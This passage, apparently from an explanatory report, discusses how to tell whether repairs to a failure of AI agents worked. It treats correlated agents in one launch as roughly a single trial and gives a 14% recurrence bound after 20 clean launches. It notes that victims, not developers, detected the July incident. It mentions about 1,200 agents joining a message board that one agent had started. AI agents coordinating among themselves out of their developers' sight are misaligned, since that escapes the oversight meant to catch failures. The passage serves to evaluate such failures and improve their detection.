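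Companies would have to be careful when counting successes, because agents in the same launch can influence one another. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July largely because one agent had started it, so a launch of 30,000 agents without a recurrence is closer to one success than to 30,000. Even after 20 separate launches without a recurrence, the chance of a recurrence in the next one could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

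Both tests also depend on people finding the failures. In July, Hugging Face published its account three days before an alert led OpenAI to its own agents. If victims keep finding failures before developers do, many others have probably gone unnoticed, and a year with few reported failures will be weak evidence that the repairs worked.
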